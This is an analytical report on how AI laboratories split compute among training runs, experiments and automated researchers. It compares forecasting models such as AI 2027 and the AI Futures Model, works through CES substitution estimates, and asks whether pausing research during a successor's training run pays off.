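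Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed this in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their model now simulates the leading AI's training run, so software improvements have to go through training before they make the AI better. This made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also lets the modellers estimate the effect of policies that would reduce the compute available for AI development. The change adds the wait for a trained model, but the update doesn't describe any fall in research during a training run, which is the effect contention would have.

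The modellers could have calculated the best shares instead of fixing them, but which shares are best depends on the deadline. A company that wanted the highest effective compute by the end of the year would do only research at first, then switch every chip to training. If the deadline were six months later, the switch would be too. Fixed percentages avoid the need to choose a deadline, but a chip may not be equally useful in each of the three uses.

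The model was most recently used in November, after METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that much acceleration by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They kept the model and its parameters and selected the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those simulations, the median date for AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers is February 2027.

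This method can only select from histories that the model can produce, and because the model's shares are fixed, none of those histories includes a company quickly moving chips from experiments to automated researchers. Something like that may have happened, though. In the middle case of the calculation for OpenAI, the share of research inference roughly quadrupled between August and October. If a similar shift caused part of Anthropic's acceleration, selecting simulations would attribute that part to better AI, and the forecast would extend it even though such a shift can't continue for long. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the acceleration such a shift explains, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong.

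### AI 2027's budget, row by row

The compute forecast behind AI 2027 gives the most detailed published breakdown of a leading company's chip use. Romeo Dean, who wrote it, modelled the company on OpenAI. The figures are percentages of all the company's compute, including the compute that serves customers. This report adds the last row, which applies its definition of s, counting both training runs and synthetic data as training.

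| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 (Q1) | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Late 2027 (Q4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
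| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Training share s (calculated) | 92% | 88% | 86% | 74% | 65% | 56% | 51% |

Dean labels this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", and gives the parts on chip production and ownership a more confident label because more public information exists about them. The budget also depends on the scenario's rapid progress, in which research goes 4 times as fast in early 2027 and 2,000 times as fast by the end of the year. It describes how a company might divide its chips under those conditions, but doesn't calculate how the division affects the pace of research.

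Dean supports the 40% figure for training runs in 2024 with a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Averaged over the year, the two jobs use about 54,000 chips, or 22% of the company's average fleet of 250,000. That is a little over half of the 40%, and Dean doesn't say what the rest is for.

The share of compute used for training runs stays at 40% through 2026 and then halves. Dean expects no large pretraining runs in 2027, when the company puts nearly all its training compute into further post-training of a model it pretrained in 2026. Post-training doesn't expand onto most of the new chips, partly because copying the weights to more sites would make them easier to steal. The new chips go first to experiments and automated researchers.

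Synthetic data generation starts at 20% of compute in 2024, or about 50,000 H100s. In Dean's example, a large unreleased model produces 5 trillion tokens of training data, and the smaller GPT-4o produces 500 trillion, of which the company keeps about one in sixteen after grading. The share peaks at 27% in early 2027, as post-training becomes more important and needs more data.

The share for experiments rises the most, from 4% to 35%. In 2024 experiments use an average of 10,000 H100s. By late 2027 AI does the research work, so progress is limited by how many ideas the company can test rather than by labour. The share for running AI researchers stops at 6% because more copies would be of little use without experiments to run. In the forecast, 6% is still enough to run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each by the end of 2027. The 1% for 2024 is based on a simple estimate that 1,000 employees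 each using a model like o1 or o3 for about 16 minutes a day would need roughly 1,000 H100s, which is less than half of the 1% in the table.

The customers' share falls from 33% to 13% because the company keeps its best models for its own research and delays releasing them. Monitoring was supposed to get one-twentieth of the compute that serves customers and runs AI researchers. That would be about 1% in late 2027, but the table has 4%. Such discrepancies are normal in a best guess, and they're a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

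Training's share of the fleet falls in the forecast, but the number of chips used for training rises because the fleet grows. The average fleet goes from 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 to 15 million in late 2027. Over the same period, training runs go from 2.1 million to 3 million, experiments go from about 1 million to more than 5 million, and every other row of the budget also gains chips. If the fleet stayed at 7 million, the late-2027 percentages would cut training runs to 1.4 million and also take chips from synthetic data and customers. The budget therefore has no example of a company reducing training to do more research, or the reverse.

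The company halves the share of its own chips that it uses for training, but its training runs' share of the world's AI chips, which is Davidson's measure, nearly doubles. In 2024 the company has about 5% of the world's AI chips and uses 40% of them for training runs, or 2% of the world total. By late 2027 it has about 18% and uses 20% of them for training runs, or almost 4% of the world total.

### The 2024 budget beside the measured figures

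Only part of AI 2027's budget can be compared with measurements, and its shares must first be recalculated as percentages of a smaller total. Training runs, synthetic data, experiments and AI researchers together make up 65% of the 2024 budget. Of that 65%, training runs account for 62%, synthetic data for 31% and experiments for 6%. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year, less than a sixth of AI 2027's 62% for training runs.

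Some of this gap arises because the two sources count different things as training. If a laboratory trained five versions of a model with reinforcement learning, using the same compute for each, and released the fifth, Denain and Wu would count one run as final and put the other four in the remainder. A forecaster dividing up the same chips might well count all five as training runs, which would make the training figure five times as high. Large models that a company never releases cause the same difficulty. Under the definition of T used here, even a failed attempt at a successor counts as training.

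Synthetic data can't explain this gap, because both sources exclude it from their training-run figures. But adding it raises AI 2027's s from 62% to 92%.

Definitions could explain the whole difference only if released models accounted for just about 6 of the 40 percentage points that AI 2027 gives to training runs, and the other 34 went to runs that never led to a released model. That is possible. If the four-month pretraining run produced nothing that OpenAI released in the period, the reinforcement learning that Dean describes would be about 13% of research and development compute, fairly close to 9.6%. But the 18 points with no stated use would still need an explanation, and the simplest is that much of this compute went to experiments.

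In AI 2027's forecast, experiments go from a small item in the compute budget to the largest one, and the company's chips become much more useful to its automated researchers. If experiments were already the main use of research chips in 2024, as the measured figures suggest, most of that shift has already happened, and a laboratory can't get the same benefit again in 2027 by moving chips out of training.

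There is less evidence against which to check the budget's later years. AI 2027 gives 30% of compute to customers in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is about half. For 2026, AI 2027 gives 4% of total compute to running AI researchers, or about 6% of research and development compute. Anthropic's figure for one week in July 2026 was about 12%, above the 7% that the budget implies for late 2027. Unless Anthropic's figure includes many experiments that agents launched, laboratories have either found more use for extra AI labour than Dean expected or are running more of it than their experiments can keep up with.

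### What depends on ignoring contention

| Model | Uses of compute it separates | What sets the shares | Do they change? | Does a training run slow research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Largest training run, AI for software research, AI for hardware research, AI for the rest of the economy, experiments | Assumed growth rates and caps | Yes, they rise after the wake-up | No |
| *GATE* (2025) | Training and inference, with research as a separate investment of money | A planner who maximises consumption | Yes | No, it takes compute from AI workers in the economy |
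| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Experiments and research labour, with no separate training budget | The modellers | No | No |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Training, experiments, automated coders | Fixed percentages | No | Only through a constant deduction |
| AI Futures Model (since August 2026) | The same | Fixed percentages | No | It delays the benefit of discoveries, but takes no additional chips from research |
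| Cunningham and colleagues (2026), baseline | Training, experiments, research inference | Fixed amounts | No | No |
| AI 2027 compute forecast (2025) | Training runs, synthetic data, experiments, AI researchers, customers, monitoring | The forecaster's judgement | Yes | The pace of research comes from the scenario, not from the budget |

A constant training share has little effect on whether the software feedback loop accelerates, because it slows every doubling equally. It has more effect on how long a takeoff lasts. In a model where better algorithms reach the researchers immediately, the last doublings can take only weeks or days, less time than any large training run. The August change to the AI Futures Model mostly affected these very fast cases. Halstead, one of the model's developers, also adjusts for delays that a mathematical model might miss. In about a quarter of the simulations,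 this adjustment sets a minimum of six months for the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at almost everything. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites retraining as an example of such a delay, because the model had left it out until recently.

Estimates for a particular laboratory also become unreliable when its training share changes. Suppose a laboratory spends 10% of its research and training compute on training, then raises the share to 50% to produce a much larger successor. The share left for research falls from 90% to 50%, and with λ at 0.6, research runs at about 70% of its previous speed. A model calibrated on the earlier period would miss this slowdown, though it would also have to allow for the better researchers that the larger successor provides.

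Davidson's result that a rising fraction makes takeoff faster depends on where the extra chips come from. A rough calculation, not Davidson's, takes the least favourable case, in which the largest run grows from 1% of the world's AI chips to 10% and every additional chip comes from the 20% used for software research. Research is left with 11% of the world's chips and, with λ at 0.6, slows to about 70% of its former speed. Davidson forecast that software would improve about 1.4-fold a year without AI automation, so the slowdown would reduce each year's effective compute by less than a tenth. The rising fraction meanwhile doubles the largest run every year, so without AI automation, competition for chips would hardly matter.

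The answer changes once software improves quickly. If efficiency were doubling every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year at full speed but only sevenfold at 70% of that speed. After a year, the slowdown would leave efficiency lower by a factor of 2.3, which slightly outweighs the doubling from the larger training run. The loss would also continue for as long as research went without those chips, while the gain from raising the fraction would end once the fraction reached its cap.

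## Dividing research compute between AI researchers and their experiments

A laboratory divides its research compute between running automated researchers (K) and running their experiments (E). The slowdown calculations so far did not include this division. How well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments affects both the best division and how much research the laboratory loses when it moves chips to training.

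### The value of the last chip

After a laboratory sets aside chips for training, it has a fixed number left to divide between AI researchers and their experiments. The best division is the one at which one more chip would add the same amount of research in either use. If one more chip would add more research when used for experiments, the laboratory gains by moving a chip there from the researchers. Each move makes experiments less scarce and researchers scarcer, so the benefit of moving another chip shrinks until there is none.

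Cunningham and colleagues derive an equivalent rule for a company that minimises its costs. Each input's share of spending should equal its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. For example, if 10% more researcher compute would raise research effort by 1% and 10% more experiment compute would raise it by 3%, experiments should have three times as many chips as the AI researchers. Companies don't know these elasticities exactly, so their spending shows only what their managers believe the elasticities to be.

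### The split in a standard formula

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Here the inputs are research labour L and experiment compute E, which together produce research effort R:

**R = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)E^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The weight on labour is α (alpha), and ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. When it is below 0, they are complements, and no amount of labour can push research past a ceiling set by the experiments. When it is exactly 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, 1% more labour always adds α% to research. Some studies report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements.

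Once AI does all the research, L = aK, where a is the researcher work done per unit of compute. Apart from a factor common to both uses, another unit of compute adds αa^ρK^(ρ−1) if it runs researchers and (1 − α)E^(ρ−1) if it runs experiments. Setting the two equal gives the best split:

**K/E = (αa^ρ / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − ρ))**

The units are set so that a laboratory staffed by people, with all its research chips running experiments, has 1 unit of labour and 1 unit of experiment compute. With α at 0.5, the two inputs matter equally at that starting point. With a at 1,000, the same chips could do a thousand times the staff's work if they all ran automated researchers. That value is fairly cautious, because Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference chips could run 20 million automated researchers, several thousand times the number of people a leading company employs in research.

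The table applies the formula to these values as an illustration and is not taken from a published study. Research effort in the human laboratory is 1. The ceiling assumes unlimited labour, with every research chip running experiments.

| ρ | Best share for researchers | Research effort at the best share | Research effort with 25% for researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% | 60 | 30 | None |
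| 0 | 50% | 16 | 14 | None |
| −0.2 | 24% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 12% | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 3% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2 |

The best share of compute to give AI researchers varies widely, but a laboratory often loses little by choosing a poor one. When ρ is between −1 and 0, giving the researchers a quarter of the chips achieves about 80% or more of the best possible result. The value of ρ matters much more for how fast research can go than for how to split the chips.

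Equal weights are also a guess. At ρ = 0, the researchers' share of compute is α, however good they are. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the elasticity for compute at about two thirds, which would give researchers a third of the chips rather than half. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* first treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Adding human labour changes its results only slightly, so that halving the growth of compute slows the growth in the length of tasks AI can do by about 45% instead of 50%.

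### Why better researchers may need fewer chips

Better AI researchers do more work per chip, which is a reason to run more of them. But they also make labour more plentiful relative to experiments, so each extra hour of labour is worth less. If labour and experiments are complements, the second effect is stronger, and the best share of compute for researchers falls.

The extreme case is the hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 chips in which each researcher uses one chip and its experiments use four more. With no training under way, the best division is 20,000 chips for researchers and 80,000 for experiments. Suppose a new model makes the researchers twice as fast, so that each can run experiments on eight chips. The laboratory then needs only about 11,000 researchers, which leaves about 89,000 chips for experiments, so research rises by only 11%.

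If researchers and experiments are substitutes, better researchers should get more of the chips. A researcher who can work out from theory which of ten designs will succeed needs to test only that one, and the chips that would have run the other nine tests can be used for more thinking of the same kind. At ρ = 0, the two effects cancel, so the best split doesn't depend on how good the researchers are.

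A smaller share of the chips can still supply far more labour. If ρ is −0.2 and a rises from a thousand to a million, the researchers' best share falls from 24% to 9%, but the work they do increases about 380-fold. The formula depends only on how much researchers improve relative to experiments, so a software advance that halves the compute needed for both leaves the best split unchanged.

The analysis so far treats AI labour as a single quantity, so that enough mediocre copies can replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much work it does per chip. The tasks left to people then limit research, however many copies a laboratory runs. With Tadepalli's preferred value for how easily one task can substitute for another, AI that can do half of the tasks could raise research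 capacity to at most 6 times what the human staff manage alone. For AI that can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Before full automation, adding chips to run AI researchers may therefore help little, even if experiments are plentiful. Tadepalli models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves the division of compute among other uses to future work.

### The splits that forecasters assume

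AI 2027 forecasts that in late 2027 the company will use 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for experiments, so the researchers get about 15% of the research compute. If a is 1,000, that split is best when ρ is about −0.34 with equal weights, or about −0.2 with a labour weight of one third. The forecast is therefore consistent with fairly mild complementarity.

The direction of change fits as well. The researchers' share of the combined total falls from 30% in early 2027 to 15% in late 2027, while they get much better. At ρ = −0.34, that fall would be right if the work done per chip rose about 36-fold. Tokens per chip rise only 1.5-fold in the forecast, so the remaining factor of 24 would have to come from better thinking. That isn't absurd in a scenario where the AI goes from an excellent programmer to a superintelligence, but the forecast includes no calculation of it.

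*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes that one fifth of compute runs the researchers. The post compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading company | A rapidly expanded version of today's staff | The world's best 100 |
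| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp stands for a real company whose 200,000 AI researchers each think 50 times as fast as a person, so each gets 50 years of working time in a calendar year. The post's guess is that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. If losing that much labour would slow progress so much, gaining a similar amount should speed it up about as much, and the post's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

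One fifth of 10 million chips runs the equivalent of 10 million researchers at human speed, or five per chip. NormalCorp has one person for every 2,500 chips, so *a* is about 12,500 before adjusting for quality. Giving researchers one fifth of the chips would be best at a ρ of about −0.17 if all the other chips ran experiments, or about −0.08 if half of them trained models instead. The post's guess of a 20-fold speed-up corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.1, if research speeds up in proportion to research effort. The post's numbers are therefore reasonably consistent, although its argument doesn't use this formula.

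Actual spending is harder to interpret. Anthropic's figure of about 12% for AI-driven research in July 2026 would be 15% of research compute if training took a fifth of the total. AI 2027 has the same split for late 2027, but the match means little because people were still doing much of Anthropic's research. With their labour added to the formula and equal weights, 15% is the best share either if ρ = 0 and the agents did about a fifth as much useful work as the staff, or if ρ = −0.9 and they did three times as much. Nobody outside the company knows which case is closer to the truth.

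### What companies' spending reveals about ρ

The most direct estimate comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if it can easily replace labour, companies should have bought much more of it per employee. The paper estimates σ from how strongly research compute per employee rose with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Its 27 company-years of data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

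They did this in two ways and got opposite answers:

- **Counting compute.** When the input is simply the amount of research compute, σ is 2.58. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so labour and compute are strong substitutes.
- **Counting frontier-sized experiments.** Here the input is research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. Because those runs grew so quickly, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computation itself got cheaper. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour.

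With equal weights and *a* = 1,000, AI researchers would get more than 99.9% of the chips under the first estimate of σ, but 0.1% if σ were zero.

The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute in every company and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so the true ratio of research to training compute may have been far higher. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't distort the estimates if the true ratio was constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

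The second estimate has another problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes. The regression then mostly tests whether companies employed fewer people as wages rose relative to compute prices, controlling for the size of their training runs. They didn't, but these companies were growing fast for many reasons, so their hiring is weak evidence about whether labour can replace experiments.

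The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It stays well above 1 in most of the paper's checks, but a different method of calculating those prices lowers it to 0.89, just below 1 and in the range for complements. At that value, the best share of compute for the AI researchers would be about a third. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

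Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper with Cunningham, which calls these findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper, and it would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also recommend randomising compute budgets. A laboratory could start now by doubling the number of agents on some projects and the number of experiment chips on others.

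### The ceiling on research speed

Studies of other industries usually find that labour and capital are complements, with ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. Davidson (2025) argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that these values are too low for AI research because of the ceilings they imply.

When ρ is negative, αL^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort approaches a ceiling of (1 − α)^(1/ρ) times experiment compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling is about 30 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times at −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing. At −1 it is 2 times, so even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would at most double the speed of software progress.

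Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and doubts one below 30. AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software, while a washing-machine factory offers few such opportunities. The industrial studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and usually over a range in which the ratio of labour to capital only about doubles. Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of experiments would do little to slow research until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

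This estimate of ρ is only as reliable as the intuition about the ceiling from which it is derived. It also depends on the weights. If labour's weight is one third, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 is about 8, and a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. The best split changes much less. With a ceiling of 30 and a at 1,000, researchers would get 20% of the chips, compared with 24% when the weights are equal. If Davidson's range is right, fully automated researchers should get between a fifth and a half of research compute.

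Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much labour. Most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They thought progress might be anywhere from 2 to 20 times as fast.

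In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour gives a twofold speed-up if ρ is about −1, tenfold at −0.2 and twentyfold at −0.07. The interviews are therefore consistent with almost anything from strong complements to nearly Cobb-Douglas. The conversion tends to overstate compute bottlenecks, because it attributes none of the shortfall to copies duplicating each other's work.

The researchers disagreed most about experiment design. One thought that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which case AI researchers might choose many more of the most valuable ones. One saw a large gain in avoiding subtle mistakes, such as running a long experiment and then realising that it answered the wrong question. They also pointed to work that needs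 little compute, such as prompting and small fine-tuning jobs.

The sample was small, and Forethought found the participants through its professional networks. In the scenario, all the copies ran on extra compute, and compute for experiments and training kept growing. The answers therefore provide some evidence about ρ but no direct evidence about how to divide a fixed number of chips.

### Whether experiments must grow with training runs

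In their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu assume that an experiment is informative only if it is large enough compared with the final training run. Suppose it has to be at least 1% as large. If the training run grows tenfold, the same research chips can run only a tenth as many useful experiments. Better algorithms don't solve this, as Chan and colleagues also note, because they improve experiments and training runs in the same proportion.

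Some techniques seem to need scale. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. A lab that experimented only on small models could have discarded it. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also brings large gains at high compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that add most to capabilities at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

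The main reply is that researchers can extrapolate by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and predicting how a large one will perform. If runs a thousandth the size of the final one are informative, a laboratory can do a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu include this as a multiplier and point out that a constant multiplier would not change their estimate of σ. But AI researchers might get better at extrapolating. If the multiplier grew as fast as the size of training runs, the number of useful experiments would stop falling.

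Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This would be strong evidence if the number had fallen a lot, but in a later exchange under the post Davidson guesses only that it has become "a bit smaller". A commenter there argues that if compute and labour were strong complements, labour should have become a hard bottleneck, because compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and labour by only three or four. Davidson accepts this as a reason to put ρ above −0.2 when the input is compute, but thinks it is weaker when the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

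Barnett found that the compute needed to develop the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year, while the compute used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year. If both trends are right, important experiments have been getting larger, but not as quickly as training runs. Barnett's sample contains only innovations that two developers adopted and described in public, so it may miss the most compute-intensive innovations that developers kept secret.

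### What a training run displaces

Suppose training the successor takes half of a laboratory's research chips. If automated researchers do all the work and run on the same chips as the experiments, research effort also halves for any value of ρ, because the laboratory can halve the compute for both the researchers and the experiments.

The value of ρ matters when some of the labour doesn't depend on those chips. People still do much of the research, and some AI researchers may run on chips built only for inference. In those cases, training takes chips only from experiments. The losses below are for a laboratory that keeps all its labour but loses half its experiment compute, again with equal weights.

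| ρ | Research lost with today's human labour | Research lost with 1,000 times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 12% |
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| −0.2 | 30% | 43% |
| −1 | 33% | 50% |

If AI labour and experiment compute are complements, each training run displaces more research when labour is plentiful relative to experiment compute, because more researchers are waiting for the chips that the run occupies. If they are substitutes, plentiful labour reduces the amount of research a run displaces, since the researchers can do more of their work without experiments.

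If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the final training run, a larger successor slows research both by leaving less compute for it and by making each experiment larger. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example raises its training share from 10% to 50%, this time to train a model with five times the compute in the same time. Its research compute falls by 44%, and each experiment needs five times as much compute, so the number it can run falls by 89%. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and experiments are the limit, research effort also falls by 89%.

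A laboratory could avoid much of this loss by planning a smaller successor. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for a training run of about 10^25 operations and do many experiments close to that size. It would then use perhaps a thousand times less training compute, which the commenter equates to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At the post's guess of 20 times the normal research speed, AutomatedCorp would make up four years in about ten weeks.

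## Whether to pause research while the successor trains

A laboratory that has decided which successor to train must still choose how many chips to train it on. Suppose it has 100,000 chips for research and training, and the successor needs 5 million chip-days. If half the chips train the successor while the other half continue research, training takes 100 days. If the laboratory pauses all research and trains on every chip, training takes 50 days, and the successor can then do research on the whole cluster for the next 50 days. Both plans produce the same model and leave 5 million chip-days for research within the 100 days, but with a pause, the successor rather than the old model does that research.

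Very little published work compares these plans. Forethought's note on retraining includes a simple model that alternates between improving the algorithms and retraining, but adds that in reality the two would overlap. In AI 2027, the company continues its experiments while it trains five models between October 2024 and December 2027, with gaps of at most about two months between runs. Neither source argues that its arrangement is better.

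Research on how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes gives some indirect support for pausing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that capabilities can't become infinite at a finite date unless it shrinks rapidly towards zero. In Burtsev (2026), *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the delay before an improvement leads to better research eventually limits how fast gains compound. Once research is fast enough, speeding it up further hardly strengthens the feedback, whereas halving the delay doubles the rate of compounding.

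Pausing shortens this delay. If the laboratory repeats its plan every 100 days, a discovery made under the split waits an average of 50 days for the next run to start and another 100 for it to finish. With a pause, it waits an average of 25 days for the run to start and another 50 for it to finish, so it reaches the researchers in half the time. But neither Ord nor Burtsev subtracts the research that a faster run displaces.

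### How much better the successor has to be

The following comparison was calculated for this reference and is not a published result. It counts the research each plan completes in the time the slower plan takes to train the successor, because after that both plans have the same successor on the same chips. That period is 1 unit of time, and the old model's research speed with every chip is 1 unit of speed.

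Under the split, research has a share 1 − s of the chips for the whole period, so it achieves (1 − s)^λ. Under the pause, the run takes a time s, which leaves 1 − s for research. If the successor is m times as productive a researcher, research then goes at a speed of m^λ, and the total is (1 − s)m^λ. Dividing the second total by the first gives the research done under the pause relative to the split:

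**m^λ × (1 − s)^(1 − λ)**

Pausing is better when this is above 1. If λ is 1, the second factor equals 1, so pausing is better for any m above 1. Twice the chips then do twice the research, which makes up for having half the time, so the laboratory should leave the research to the better model.

If λ is 0.5, squeezing research into fewer days on more chips gets less done. In the example, the whole cluster works only 1.41 times as fast as half of it, so 50 days on every chip achieve what 71 days on half the chips would. The successor has to make up the difference, which requires an m above 2. If the training run needs only a fifth of the chips, an m above 1.25 is enough. The table gives the value of m above which pausing is better.

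| λ | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.59 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 1.68 | 5.0 | 43 |

If λ is 1.4, the average reported by Chan and colleagues, pausing would be the better choice at s = 0.5 even if the successor were slightly worse than the old model. That result is a good reason not to apply the figure to chips reallocated within one laboratory. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1.

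A complete pause is never the best plan when λ is below 1, even where it beats an even split. The first few chips left in research add the most speed, so the laboratory should keep some there. With λ at 0.5 and m at 2, the pause and the even split tie, but putting 83% of the chips on the run beats both by about 15%. The run then takes 60 days, and research continues at 41% of full speed on the other 17% of the chips. The best share for the run rises to 93% if m is 4 and falls to 62% if m is 1.25.

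### What is known about m

Productivity in the formula means research per unit of compute, counting the compute used for experiments, so a successor can be a much better thinker and still have a low m. In the earlier example, where doubling the researchers' speed raised research by only 11%, m is 1.11, which is too low to justify pausing if s and λ are both 0.5.

A successor that chooses better experiments gets around this limit. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill on eight AI research problems. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them on a single H100. The model's score is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. Leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 5 months. If all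 research improved at that rate, a model that replaced its predecessor after three months would have an m of 2, and one that did so after six months would have an m of 4.

The same experiments give a much lower figure if progress is measured by the quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's, regardless of how much compute the models used. That quality doubled only every 14.6 months, so m would be 1.15 after three months and 1.33 after six. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and much frontier research has neither. The models they tested came from companies whose supply of chips was growing, so successors trained on fixed hardware would probably improve more slowly.

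Measuring m as *TasteVal* does strengthens the case for pausing. The formula gives m the exponent λ because it treats a successor with an m of 2 as equivalent to twice as many copies of the old model. But in *TasteVal*, a ratio of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware. That doubles the speed of research directly, so m needs no exponent. With s and λ both at 0.5, pausing is then better if m is above 1.41.

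### The premises

The calculation assumes that:

- the run works as efficiently on the whole cluster as on part of it;
- research can stop and restart without loss;
- research speeds up with more chips to the extent that λ describes;
- the run needs no research while it is under way;
- the laboratory knows m before the run ends.

The premise that training can make good use of the whole cluster is probably the weakest, and if it fails, the case for splitting the compute gets stronger. In training, many chips each process part of a batch of data, then combine their results to update the weights. More chips can process bigger batches, but beyond some size a bigger batch hardly improves the update, so the run needs almost as many updates as before. Combining results is also slow when the chips are at distant sites. According to AI 2027's forecast, OpenAI's data centres probably weren't well enough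 connected in 2024 for a run much larger than its main cluster of about 100,000 chips could handle.

Even a moderate loss of efficiency matters. Suppose that in the 100-day example, doubling the chips makes the run only 1.4 times as fast. The run then takes 71 days instead of 50, which leaves 29 for research. With λ at 0.5, the successor now needs an m above 6 instead of 2. Even with λ at 1, it needs an m above 1.75.

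The low thresholds for small runs are therefore misleading. At the shares that Denain and Wu estimated for final runs, the table makes pausing look as if it has almost no downside, but those thresholds hold only if a run designed for a tenth of the chips would go ten times as fast on all of them. If the run went only three times as fast, the threshold at λ = 0.5 would be about 2, not 1.11. A sensible laboratory would give the run as many chips as the run could use well and leave the rest in research.

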